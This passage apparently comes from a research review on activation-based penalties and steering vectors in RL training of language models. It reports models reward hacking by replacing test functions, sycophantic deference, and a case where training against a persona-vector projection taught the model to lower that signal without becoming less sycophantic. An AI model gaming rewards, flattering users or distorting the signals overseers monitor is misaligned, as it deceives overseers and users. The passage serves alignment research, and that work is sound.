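The formula from the Beam report may explain why the penalty did better. Removing the direction makes hacks rarer, which lowers f, but any hack that still occurs receives the full reward and has a high advantage, so hacking still spreads, though more slowly. A penalty lowers Ā, and if Ā becomes negative, training works against the trait. Wu and Tang add that the weights can adapt to produce hacks without the removed direction.

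The size of the penalty, α, matters for the same reason. The penalty multiplies the reward by 1 − α·σ(z), where z is the rollout's standardised shortcut score and σ is the logistic function. At z = 1 and α = 1, a successful hack's reward falls from 3.5 to 0.94, which is still more than the 0.5 for honest code that runs but fails the tests. At α = 2, it falls to −1.6. Phi-4-mini's hacking rate was 84.0% at α = 1 and 24.9% at α = 2.

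The paper describes the score as coming from the last token of the prompt. This must be a mistake, because all the rollouts in a group share a prompt, so they would all get the same score and no penalty. The experiments presumably used the response instead.

Ariahw and colleagues also based penalties on a classifier trained on activations. The classifier was right about only 80% of rollouts, but the penalties eliminated hacking in all three runs. With a simulated detector that was 90% accurate and made random errors, hacking emerged in one of three runs. The classifier may have responded to early signs of hacking that the official labels missed.

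A Stanford student's course project gives a less encouraging result for sycophancy. The student trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on multiple-choice questions in which the user says they believe a wrong answer. In one condition, the reward also penalised responses that another language model judged deferential. Judged deference fell by 4.4 and 7.5 points out of 100 in two runs, but the projection onto the sycophancy persona vector rose slightly in both. The rise was about a tenth of the projection's normal spread, so it could reflect a small change in wording that has little to do with sycophancy.

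The student then added the projection itself to the penalty. The projection fell by about 1.2 times its normal spread, while judged deference did not change significantly. The model had apparently learned to lower the projection without becoming less sycophantic. Wu and Tang's penalty did reduce actual hacking, perhaps because replacing a test function is a concrete act that their direction detects almost perfectly, whereas deference is a matter of degree. It seems sensible to keep at least one measure of the trait out of the reward, so that training does not directly reward distorting it.

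### Unintended traits in steered samples

Steering rollouts toward a wanted behaviour could also spread unwanted traits. For example, if the examples used to build an expertise vector sounded overconfident, the vector might make the steered rollouts sound overconfident too. Training could then reinforce the overconfidence along with the expertise. This is an inference from how the methods work, and no experiment seems to have tested it directly.

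VSPO looks especially likely to reinforce unwanted traits carried by the steering vector, because its reward rises with steering intensity. Any trait the vector carries is therefore correlated with the reward, even if it doesn't help with the task. When five rollouts with VSPO's example intensities have equal task rewards, their advantages run from −1.41 to 1.41. If overconfidence appears only in the two rollouts with the highest intensities, its frequency f is 0.4 and its average advantage Ā is 1.06, so f × Ā is 0.42. Five unsteered rollouts with equal task rewards would not reinforce it. ASE rewards only correct answers, so it should reinforce a carried trait much less, unless the trait happens to accompany correct answers.

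Meek and colleagues provide evidence for the first half of this argument, that a vector can encode more than its label suggests. When they added their hacking vector while the model wrote short stories, the protagonists lied more often. Steering away from hacking also pushed the coding agent toward finishing its task, because the sentences in which the model declined to hack usually came just before it submitted its work. If developers rewarded rollouts for steering away from hacking, the model might learn to cheat less but also to give up sooner.

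Before training, developers could check whether a steering vector introduces unwanted traits by scoring a few hundred steered responses for sycophancy, overconfidence, false statements and stopping too early. After training, they could score the trained model without the vector, along with a model trained with plain GRPO. Comparing the scores would show whether training with the vector had reinforced those traits.
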